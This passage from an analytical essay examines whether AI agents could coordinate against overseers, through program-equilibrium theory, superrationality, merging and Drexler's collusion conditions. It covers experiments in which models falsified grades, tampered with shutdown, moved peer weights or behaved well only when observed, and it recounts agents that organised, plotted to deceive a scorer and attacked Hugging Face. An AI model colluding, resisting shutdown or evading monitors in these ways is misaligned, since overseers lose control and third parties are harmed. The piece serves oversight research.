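4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *S*.
5. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The same reasoning works for two FairBots written in different programming languages. As long as the axioms don't lead to false conclusions, FairBot never cooperates with a partner that defects against it.

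A real computer can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies FairBots that stop after a fixed amount of search. Two of these FairBots cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough, but both defect if it is too low to complete any proof.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, which is a weakness for conspirators because defecting would get it a payoff of 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and exploits unconditional cooperators. A conspiracy of PrudentBots would therefore cooperate only with programs that don't let others exploit them.

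Programs can also predict a partner by running it. Two programs that each begin by running the other would never finish, but they can avoid this if each cooperates immediately with a probability of 5 per cent, and otherwise runs its partner and copies what the partner does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both partners cooperate. Against a partner that always defects, the program cooperates by mistake only 5 per cent of the time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider this kind of program relatively robust, because its response depends on how its partner acts and not on how the partner's code is written.

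### Why the proofs don't yet apply to language models

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests that games between programs that can read each other's code are a natural model for interacting AI agents. But nobody can yet prove from a language model's weights how it will treat a partner, so today's agents cannot use FairBot's method.

Comparing files is much easier, and two agents with access to their own weights could confirm that they are copies. But a match would be weaker evidence that they will cooperate than it is for Tennenholtz's programs, which contain an explicit rule to cooperate with an identical partner. A model's weights contain no such rule, and its behaviour also depends on instructions and memory. An agent would also need to know that its partner is running the file it presented. The company that hosts both agents could confirm this but has no reason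 to help them conspire. Agents that had taken over the servers could check for themselves.

Simulation is the most practical way for copies to predict each other's responses. An agent that can start new instances could give one its partner's instructions, describe the plot and see how it responds. The prediction could still fail if the partner's memory contains something the agent doesn't know about. Overseers can run the same test with the partner's actual memory.

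### Reasoning from similarity

Copies may be able to cooperate without inspecting each other. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should cooperate because they can expect to reach the same conclusion. He called this *superrationality*. Howard, one of the earlier writers on CliqueBot, compared the players to two good students working out the same sum (quoted by Barasz and colleagues). If the agents in the fraud example must likewise reach the same answer, each is choosing between 3 for both and 1 for both, so it should stay silent.

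The argument does not need perfect similarity. Let *r* be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the agent. Staying silent is then worth 3*r* on average, and reporting is worth

*r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r*.

Silence is better when 7*r* > 5, that is, when *r* is above about 71 per cent. Two copies with the same instructions could easily exceed that. A copy that makes payments and a copy told to look for fraud may not, because they are no longer doing the same calculation.

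Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Reporting is worth 2 more than silence if the partner has already decided to stay silent, and 1 more if the partner has decided to report. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Barasz and colleagues also quote, thought that rational players must be able to exploit bad play. He compared players who assume everyone thinks as they do to a bridge expert who keeps losing and blames opponents for not playing correctly. An overseer needs to know which kind of reasoning a model follows in practice, but doesn't need to settle which kind is right.

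### Copies that cannot talk

Experiments have begun to measure how well copies coordinate without communicating. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested 13 language models in one-off games, telling each model only that the other players were running the same model. It compared the results with a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. In the fraud example, the Nash equilibrium is for both agents to report.

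The two-player games came in seven types, with two to ten options per player. Two leading commercial models consistently did better than the equilibrium, and in several types they came close to the best joint result. Most models with freely downloadable weights made only partial gains, which varied sharply by game type. Performance fell substantially in team games with four or more interchangeable agents, especially with more options.

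One possible reason is that teams often need their members to do different things. Suppose four copies must each alter a different file out of four. If they reason identically, they all choose the same file, and if they choose at random, they cover all four only about 9 per cent of the time (4!/4⁴). Human plotters solve this by talking, so cutting off communication could seriously hinder a large group of copies even if it did little to stop a pair.

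Similarity is more useful when everyone has to make the same choice. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option a *focal point* if it stands out enough for people to choose it without discussion. For example, two people who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place may both go to the main railway station. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to a range of models and points out that the options that stand out to them may differ from those that stand out to people. If so, an overseer may be unable to guess which option a group of agents will choose.

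*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) examines coordination between instances of one model that are completely isolated and have never interacted. It suggests that when they succeed, the likely cause is tendencies they acquired in training. Keeping the instances apart would not remove those tendencies.

A model could be good at coordinating in a game without being inclined to act against its overseers. The researchers also told the models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* that they were dealing with copies of themselves, an advantage that real agents may lack. A company could withhold this information, although agents might work it out from each other's writing.

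### Merging instead of bargaining

Conspirators need to trust each other only while they remain separate. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI since the 1990s, argued in *trade or merge?* (2008) that AI systems might find it easier to become one system than to keep an agreement. Dai compared two ways for companies to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and each misses opportunities because it doesn't know what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and employees work for the company's benefit instead of their own. Dai thought that merging might be much more attractive to AI systems, which could build a new system to pursue their combined goals.

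Suppose that a *utility function*, a numerical score for every possible outcome, describes what each system values. If the two functions are *U*₁ and *U*₂, the new system could maximise

*wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂,

where the weight *w* reflects how much bargaining power the first system had. The two could build the new system in a place that both can monitor, transfer their resources to it in small steps and then shut down. Neither would have to trust the other with much at any stage.

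In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai drew two conclusions from this possibility. The first answered Robin Hanson, who had compared people in a future dominated by machines to retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the inhabitants to respect property rights. Hanson hoped that the laws that kept peace among the machines would also protect people. Dai argued that machines that could merge would not need such laws, so people could not rely on the machines' self-interest to keep the laws in force.

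Dai's second conclusion is that a system humans can shut down or alter might be unable to merge with one they can't control, because the merged system would have to be either controllable or not. If merging makes systems more powerful, controllable ones could then lose out to their rivals.

These arguments assume systems that nobody can build yet. Language models have no explicit utility functions to combine, and researchers can't reliably read their goals from their weights. Even if their goals were known, the systems would have to agree on *w*, and each could try to improve its share by making threats. Merging may become possible gradually, in which case overseers would have some warning.

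A common owner can produce part of the same effect with existing technology. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, imagined a world in which everyone has a loyal AI representative and corporations have representatives too. Even if a corporation's agents were no more capable than anyone else's, they could share information and strategies freely, while the agents of separate people would have different aims and might struggle to act together. Corporations would gradually gain power over individuals. Kulveit has little experimental evidence for this, and wrote that his group had cut back its experiments on bargaining between AI systems for lack of money. But the prediction doesn't require the agents to agree in secret, because their owner can design them to cooperate.

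### Playing AI systems against one another

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, is more hopeful. Its book *Gaming the Future* argues that a variety of AI systems could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. An earlier post by the institute endorsed Brin's proposal that rival systems hold one another to account. The post also records the writer Michael Anissimov's objection that many possible minds would not care about an invitation to join a society, because the human urge to belong evolved over millions of years of living in groups. The institute replied that AI systems needn't feel grateful, because the benefits of belonging would be so great that joining would be their only rational choice.

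In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, considered 20 *superintelligences* (systems far more capable than any person), each with different goals. He thought they would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because joining their agreements would require reasoning reliably about their code, which only they could do.

In his main example, one system designs microscopic machines and has a hidden goal of making as many staples as possible. Another system checks the designs and has a hidden goal of making paperclips. Humans hope the checker will report a dangerous design, but the designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gains far more by staying silent than by reporting the design. The designer can make the offer even if it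 can't work out the checker's goal.

Yudkowsky noted that human-level intelligences can't verify such commitments, so his argument doesn't show that today's agents can make these deals. He added a version that avoids the problem, in which the designer hides a new superintelligence inside its design, and a superhuman checker can see that the new system would divide everything between the designer and the checker.

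*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* makes a similar argument about systems with different goals. A commenter on the post compared humanity to the leader of a developing country who tries to play two rival industrial powers against each other. The powers compete, but they communicate better with each other than with the leader, and they soon see through the scheme.

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can make such alliances fail. In his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed organising AI as many specialised services instead of a few general agents. He adapted the report's argument about collusion in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which contrasts conditions that help agents collude with conditions that hinder them.

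| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents |
| Plots that survive a defector | Plots that one defector can ruin |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | A few controlled channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Different knowledge |

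Drexler argues that developers already have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column. Several different systems competing to propose plans should produce better plans, and different critics should find more faults. Humans would choose between the proposals, and other specialised systems would carry out the chosen plan. Developers can also use models that stay fixed and keep no memory of earlier tasks, so no system can return a favour.

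A simple calculation shows why the first two conditions help. Suppose that a payments agent can steal 100, but needs the silence of *n* auditors. Any one of them can expose the theft and collect a reward of 10. If the thieves share the money equally, each gets

100/(*n* + 1).

With one auditor, the share for staying silent is 50, more than the 10 a report is worth, so the auditor stays silent. With ten auditors, the share falls to about 9, so each would rather report. But if the auditors are copies that care only about their combined gains, silence is worth 100 to the group and a report is worth 10, however many auditors the company adds. Adding auditors therefore provides little protection unless their goals differ.

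The calculation also suggests why Yudkowsky and Drexler reach different conclusions. A company can offer auditors more than their share of a stolen payment but not more than a twentieth of the universe, so for plots of that size Drexler has to rely on stopping the systems from making a deal. Giving them different goals would not be enough, because a system that wants staples and one that wants paperclips both do better by dividing the world than by leaving it to humans. They would have nothing to gain from a deal only if their goals were exactly opposed, and nobody knows how to set AI systems' goals that precisely.

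Drexler's conditions are more plausible for systems that answer separate questions than for agents that spend weeks on a task. Such agents are often more useful if they can remember earlier work, talk freely and see what their colleagues are doing, so a company that wants to save money will be tempted to choose the options in the left-hand column. Variety is also hard to obtain because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. These similarities are a reason to test whether agents with different names would report one another, though they do not prove that the agents have similar goals.

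### Would copies stay united?

Critics of Madisonian schemes for AI argue that checks and balances work on people because no individual can do much alone. An ambitious politician needs soldiers, officials and donors, and others can see the alliance forming and resist it. An AI system could copy itself, combine the memories of its copies and operate any number of machines. To check it, the other systems would have to notice every attempt to expand, even in a remote data centre.

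Defenders of these schemes reply that copying creates weaknesses. Copies that stay perfectly synchronised amount to one system that rivals can attack in many places, and they all share the same flaws. If copies aren't synchronised, their experiences will make them different. A copy under threat might then betray the others, and it would be a dangerous enemy because it knows how they think. The defenders also expect other AI systems to resist any system that tries to dominate them. Even after a successful revolt against humans, the rebels would depend on power stations and server factories, and they would distrust their allies for having taken part in the revolt.

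The reply is sound about synchronisation, because agents that share a memory can all absorb the same false message, and an overseer who reads that memory learns about all of them at once. It is less convincing about betrayal. Most deployed models have weights that stay fixed during use, so copies of a model diverge only through stored memories, which they could exchange or an engineer could erase. A copy that values only the group's goal also has no reason to betray the others to save itself.

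## Do machine agents have needs that make them keep shared rules?

Suppose twenty families fish the same lake and agree on a limit for each boat. Every family needs the lake to still have fish next year, so each has a reason to want the limit. The families also compete for the same fish. If one boat takes 100 too many, the other 19 families lose about five each, and a family will report the cheat if it would lose less than that by reporting.

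Democratic checks work only when members share a need and are also rivals. A tourist who leaves a lake on Friday has no use for next year's fish and little reason to respect the catch limit. Two brothers who share one income need the lake, but neither will report the other for catching 100 extra fish, because their household gains far more than it loses. Hume's circumstances of justice cover the shared need, and *The Federalist 51* covers the rivalry in its argument that ambition must counteract ambition.

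An instance that will shut down when it finishes its task is in much the same position as the tourist. Copies that pursue the same goal resemble the brothers.

### What almost any goal requires

Agents with different goals may still have some needs in common. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some intermediate steps are useful for a wide range of final goals. An agent that designs medicines and an agent that plays chess both need computing power and electricity, and neither can succeed after someone has shut it down. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which lists protecting itself, improving itself, acquiring resources and preserving its current goals among a system's drives. An agent that wants to cure a disease has a reason to preserve that goal, because it would expect less progress on the cure if someone changed it to want something else. Nick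 Bostrom developed the argument further in *Superintelligence* (2014).

There is some evidence that models can act on this reasoning. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Some tried to disable the mechanisms overseeing them or to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. But in some of these tests, researchers gave the models their goal in the instructions, so those tests are weaker evidence of what agents want in ordinary work.

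Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that agents would value shared rules. Two agents that want the same server have a common need, but that need makes them competitors. The fishing families accept a limit because none of them can keep the others off the lake. An agent that could take every server would need computing power as much as any other agent, but it would have no reason to accept a rule for sharing it.

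The argument also works best for goals that have no end. An agent told to find as many prime numbers as possible could always use another server, but one told to book a flight needs only a little computing time and gains nothing from running longer once it has the ticket. Salmi (2022), in *A democratic way of controlling artificial general intelligence*, assumes such modest needs. In his thought experiment about AI systems as citizens, a computer has no interest in more electricity than it needs, and reproduction matters less to it because its lifetime is unlimited. This is reasonable for one machine with a limited job, but an agent with an endless goal could spread to other machines, so its demand for electricity would keep growing.

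Another doubt is whether AI systems would want to copy or improve themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib argued that they may have reasons to avoid both. One possible reason is that a copy or an improved successor could have different goals and compete with the original for the same resources.

### Needs that an engineer can change

Human needs support shared rules partly because they are alike, so people can predict what a stranger would fight to keep. Some needs, such as the need for food, can also be fully met, so a society that feeds everyone removes one cause of revolt, though people's appetite for wealth and status is harder to satisfy. Nobody can edit these needs, so a government that cuts off its citizens' water can expect resistance.

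Agents all need computing power and electricity, but the amount they need is limited only if the goal behind it is limited. These needs are also easy to change. If an agent objects to a rule, its principal can rewrite the agent's instructions in a minute instead of changing the rule. An agent that has followed the rules for a year may also stop following them after an update.

Salmi thought that an agent able to reprogram itself quickly could not be a good citizen, because allying with a partner that could change its mind in an instant would be very risky. He therefore assumed that his imagined citizens held stable opinions, and added that they would have a reason to, because people who keep changing their minds about important things lose influence. The prospect of losing influence might restrain an agent from editing itself, as long as others can recognise it afterwards, but it would not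 restrain an owner who edits the agent for his own purposes.

Developers could also use this power to make agents value the rules. The rules would then depend on the developer's continued support, and the developer might not train the next version of the model to value them.

### When equal shares lose their purpose

Needs can also differ too much in size. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources a *super-beneficiary*. A digital mind might be one because it runs so fast that it lives through centuries in a year, or because it costs almost nothing to sustain. The philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from whatever it consumes that maximising total happiness would mean sacrificing everyone else to it.

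One argument for equal shares is that people have similar needs and benefit less from each extra unit. Suppose a person gets √*x* of well-being from *x* units of electricity. Two people who split 100 units equally get a total of 2 × √50 ≈ 14.1, compared with 10 if one of them takes everything. Now replace one person with a mind that gets 10√*x* of well-being. An equal split yields about 77.8, but the total is highest, at about 100.5, when the mind gets 99 units and the person gets 1. In general, if each member gets *a*√*x* of well-being, the total is highest when shares are proportional to *a*², so a mind that is ten times as efficient would get 100 times as much electricity.

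Few people would vote for that division. As a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom considered giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. They thought this share could still leave humans very well off if digital minds made the world rich enough.

People may also want equal shares because whoever holds 99 per cent of the electricity can take the last 1 per cent too, and this reason gets stronger as needs diverge. And the calculation doesn't apply to agents without well-being. But a population that includes super-beneficiaries would have trouble agreeing on rules that all its members could accept, because an equal division would waste most of the possible benefit and the efficient one would leave humans unable to protect themselves from the other members.

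### Copies as a permanent faction

Human factions tend to break up because their members also belong to other groups. A farmer may side with debtors on interest rates, with exporters on tariffs and with a religious minority on schools, so people who lose one vote can hope to win the next. Copies with one goal judge all three issues by that goal. If they hold 51 of 101 votes and always agree, the other 50 members never win a vote against them. Opponents also can't easily win over a few copies, because an offer that appeals to one will appeal to all those that know about it.

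Copies that cared only about detecting fraud might do no harm, in which case they would not be a faction in Madison's sense. But if their goal turned out to be harmful, none of the copies would want to oppose it, and outsiders would not have enough votes to stop them.

Salib and Goldstein would describe even millions of copies as one decision-maker if the copies had identical goals and could coordinate. They also think the first highly capable system might discourage investment in other systems, which would leave people facing a single actor.

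Copies with different principals are more likely to be real rivals. If one copy negotiates for a landlord and another for a tenant, the tenant's copy has a reason to expose a leak that the landlord's copy has hidden. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that if groups of people in conflict each successfully aligned an AI system to their own narrow interests, the systems would be in conflict too. Salmi adds that some systems may gain more by allying with some humans than by joining other systems against all humans.

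A company could create this kind of rivalry by having its auditing agent work for an insurer that pays for losses rather than for the managers whose payments it audits. This would work only if copies put their principals' interests ahead of any tendency to favour one another.

### How models treat other models

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models cooperate more with players that resemble them. Nine models played a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is like staying silent about a shared fraud. The researchers told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent, and sampled every decision ten times.

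When the instructions didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of samples at 80 per cent similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher levels.

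These results give companies reason to be cautious about relying on similar agents to expose each other, but they don't show that the agents are loyal to each other. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. Kundu and colleagues also cite a study in which cooperation depended more on whether models expected to reason alike than on whether they were the same model.

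Cooperation was harder in groups, and the paper's theory suggests why. Suppose each of the other players follows a change of strategy with probability *b*. In equilibrium, a player can then fall short of the best common strategy by at most

*R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹),

where *R* is the difference between the player's best and worst payoffs and *n* is the number of players. If *b* is 0.9, the possible shortfall is 10 per cent of *R* for two players but 57 per cent for nine. A large group of merely similar agents therefore has a much weaker guarantee of cooperating than a pair has.

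The models may have been responding to the wording of the prompt, and some of the evidence supports this. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and some cooperated less when the prompt described the same measure in terms of differences.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, also found that wording matters. In their public goods game, two players each received 10 points a round and could put any number of them into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each point contributed therefore returned only 0.8 to the player who gave it. The researchers told some models that they were playing another AI agent and told others, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

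Under instructions to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round when told it was playing itself, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 0.4 less. Under selfish instructions, both models tended to contribute more when told this. Long and Teplica then rephrased the prompts, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasons. The differences under collective instructions shrank to about 0.5 points for GPT-4o and 0.3 for Claude Sonnet 4, and most of the others shrank too. The original effects are therefore hard to attribute to a stable attitude towards copies.

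An auditor can also be lenient without intending to protect anyone. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate actions as safer and more correct when they believe they took them themselves. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that it had made itself after reading an attacker's hidden instructions. The bias was strongest when a model judged work it had just produced and weaker when it judged the work of other models or humans. A company should therefore avoid asking an agent to approve its own work at the end of a task, and could test whether a fresh instance is stricter.

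Protecting another agent from shutdown is more serious. In experiments by Potter and colleagues (2026), a model had to grade another agent or manage the server that stored that agent's weights, and doing the job honestly would get the other agent shut down or deleted. Some models falsified grades, tampered with the shutdown mechanism or moved the weights, and they did so more often if the records described a good working relationship with the other agent.

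*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the original study with five of its models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while some of Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. More reasoning made Gemini protect its peers more often and GPT-5.2 less often. In OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish its training stages, the rates of four kinds of misconduct totalled 15 to 18 per cent at each stage. Later training reduced the removal of weights but increased cases where the model behaved well only when observed.

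The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested did not protect AI agents significantly more than people, which counts against the idea that models feel solidarity with other AI systems. However, an auditor that protects its friends is unreliable whether they are AI or human. Separating auditors from the agents they audit, so that they build up no history together, may be a useful precaution.

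The scenarios were artificial, and models may have treated them as stories in which a loyal colleague saves a friend. In the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it recognised the conflict with its instructions and justified its actions in 99 per cent of its written reasoning, so it probably wasn't confused, though it may still have been role-playing. An overseer needs to know whether models behave the same way in real work, where a model that was role-playing a theft of weights would still move them.

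Reporting a cheat usually requires giving something up, so agents must also be willing to make sacrifices to enforce the rules. Like the fishing families, each agent would benefit if someone else did the reporting. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied seven model families in a public goods game where agents could join an institution whose members paid to enforce cooperation. Models that reason at length tended to cooperate less than simpler ones.

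These experiments suggest that instructions, shared history and expected similarity all affect how one agent treats another, so a company can't assume either that copies will be rivals or that they will be accomplices. None of the experiments measured how often agents report a copy's misconduct in ordinary work.

### Why each side might strike first

Agents and humans may also need a reason to keep rules with each other. Salib and Goldstein, who helped propose A-corps, start from current law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the owner does better by replacing it. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist, and the police and perhaps the army would side with the owner.

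They model the conflict as a game between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level ability. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting down or retraining the systems. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI systems'.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
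| Humans ignore AI systems | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. The numbers are illustrative, but their order depends on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys part of them, and that attacking is better than defending. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, in which peace might be easier.

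Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, since they already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose humans still make the systems work for them but treat them well enough that obedience is worth 1,500 to the systems and 3,500 to humans. The systems then prefer obeying to going to war, which is worth 1,000 to them, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the systems alone, which is worth 3,000 to humans.

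That solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than 3,000. AI systems would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans could gain by breaking it.

### What property and contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. A treaty against war would be useless, because the winner would control the courts. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading an hour of computing power for help with a vaccine. Both sides gain from each bargain and can make another afterwards.

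If each side gains 3 from every bargain, then after 1,667 bargains each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have had by attacking first. As long as neither side knows which bargain will be the last, each can do better by continuing to trade. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

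In this model, trading is better than attacking only if the players are very patient. Salib and Goldstein write that players who valued later gains less would generally just need more bargains. But if each bargain is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is still better. The same is true if trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending after each bargain. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might not be patient enough, unless the gains from trade grow quickly.

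Each side also has to trust the other. Let *V* be the total value of peaceful trade to each side, and *p* the probability that the other side will trade instead of attacking. Trading is the better choice if

*pV* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*),

or *p* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). If trade is worth 6,000, each side has to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other will be peaceful. If it is worth 14,000, 10 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, and suggest that granting legal rights would help by showing that humans intend to trade.

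These rights do not include a vote. US courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who can't vote in federal elections. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether AI systems should have political rights. Trade could give agents a reason to keep the peace even if they have no say over who governs.

### If agents can copy themselves

Copying makes war more attractive and trade less attractive. For example, if backups raised the value of striking first from 5,000 to 8,000, keeping the peace would take 2,667 bargains instead of 1,667.

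Copying also lowers the price of an agent's work. If anyone can start another copy, an agent that charges much more than its computing costs will lose its customers to a cheaper copy. Most of the gains would then go to customers and the owners of the computers. If an agent's gain per bargain fell from 3 to 0.3, it would need 16,667 bargains. Copies with a common goal could keep prices up by refusing to undercut each other, but then people would be trading with a united bloc.

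Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to reproduce, because sudden growth in their numbers could upset the incentives for peace. They would also let the law withdraw an agent's rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. These limits are sensible, but the companies that own the agents make money by running more copies, so the limits would have to bind them too.

Peace is also harder to model if the copies have different goals. The game treats all AI systems as one player, but in practice a single group that expected to win could start a war that every other group wanted to avoid.

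### If agents need nothing from people

Trade requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even if AI systems were better at every task, because of *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that half-hour.

An AI system can copy itself, so it may not be short of time. Suppose it can repair a server with a robot that uses two hours of chip time and one unit of electricity. A human can do the repair without the chip but needs three units of electricity for food, heat and light. If chips are scarce and electricity is plentiful, the system will hire the human. If electricity is scarce, it will use the robot, and it may also gain by taking the electricity that keeps the human alive. Salib and Goldstein concede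 that their argument fails in the second case, because the system would do better by seizing the power supply.

Even when chips are scarce, comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than conquest, which would also give the system the humans' land and power stations. The system might keep some humans alive to do the repairs. Peace is the better choice only if human work under free exchange is worth more to the system than everything it could capture in an attack, minus what it would lose in the war.

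People could sell resources instead of work, but Salib and Goldstein expect this to help only until the agents have the resources. Renting would help for longer. If people kept the power stations and sold electricity by the month, agents would have to keep trading with them. But this would protect people only while they could cut off the supply and stop the agents from building their own power stations.

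## What did about 1,200 OpenAI agents do when they found a way to talk?

In July 2026, OpenAI was putting tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and made their own rules. Within three days, hundreds were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 took part in all. No person had told them to organise or to attack anyone. Most experiments on how agents treat one another involve far fewer agents, in short games or staged scenarios whose rules the researchers choose.

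The fullest account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two of its staff and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack shared weights, because they were instances of one research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. All of the agents shared infrastructure.

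### How the board began

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken that way, so many agents had a task with no legitimate solution. The agents all installed software from the same server inside OpenAI. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task realised that it could leave short notes on that server for others to read, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

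Other agents had done something similar before. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behaviour to a training run in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found agents using an improvised message board, and decided the test could continue. The server failed under the agents' activity on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. Erasing the messages did not stop the group from forming again, because new instances could rediscover the method.

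Within hours, agents on the new board had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without using the intended weakness. But they concluded from a published paper about the test that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way, so they set out together to deceive it. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where many agents hoped to find information about how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

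### Owners, holds and vetoes

Hundreds of agents working on the same files soon interfered with one another's work, so they developed rules. An *owner* was the agent responsible for a task or a shared file. Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, STOP to tell them to halt work, and VETO to block a proposal. By METR's count, about 3,800 of the roughly 63,000 written messages served mainly to coordinate work in this way.

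In one case, a team relied on a file that only its owner was supposed to change. The file disappeared and the owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy, but wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. Although there was no court to enforce precedent, the teammate followed it by checking how long another agent had waited in a similar situation. It then announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and held off making changes itself.

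The rules worked less well elsewhere. One agent found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. Another saw that many agents were violating a hold but decided to respect it anyway. Compliance was voluntary, and the rules METR describes include no penalty for breaking them.

The most important coordinator joined about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget, so the founder sent it notes on the work so far and let it take over. It then directed hundreds of agents in several projects. METR estimates that it issued about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and that its share fell from about 20 per cent on its first day to 5 per cent by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received work that originated with it.

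This coordinator held its position because of the notes, its large budget and other agents' willingness to accept its assignments. The agents had not elected it, and the rules gave members no way to dismiss it. Its share of the assignments was modest, and agents could get work from several other coordinators, so no single agent controlled the board. But the coordinators were dividing up a common project, and none of them had the opposing ambitions that *The Federalist 51* relies on to make one office block another.

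Rules about who may approve or block something also depend on knowing who is speaking, and anyone could post on the board under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action. About half an hour later, an agent published a *public key*, which others could use to check that it had signed a message. At least 19 agents posted keys within two and a half hours, and they had signed 429 messages by the end of the day. METR believes the agent that published the first key wanted the scheme largely so that agents could prove who was giving a HOLD, a VETO or permission to proceed.

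A signature shows that two messages came from the holder of the same key. It doesn't show who holds the key or how many other keys that agent has, so the scheme prevented impersonation but not Sybil attacks. The scheme also relied on agents checking signatures, and at least one acted on a signed message without checking.

### Forty seconds to object

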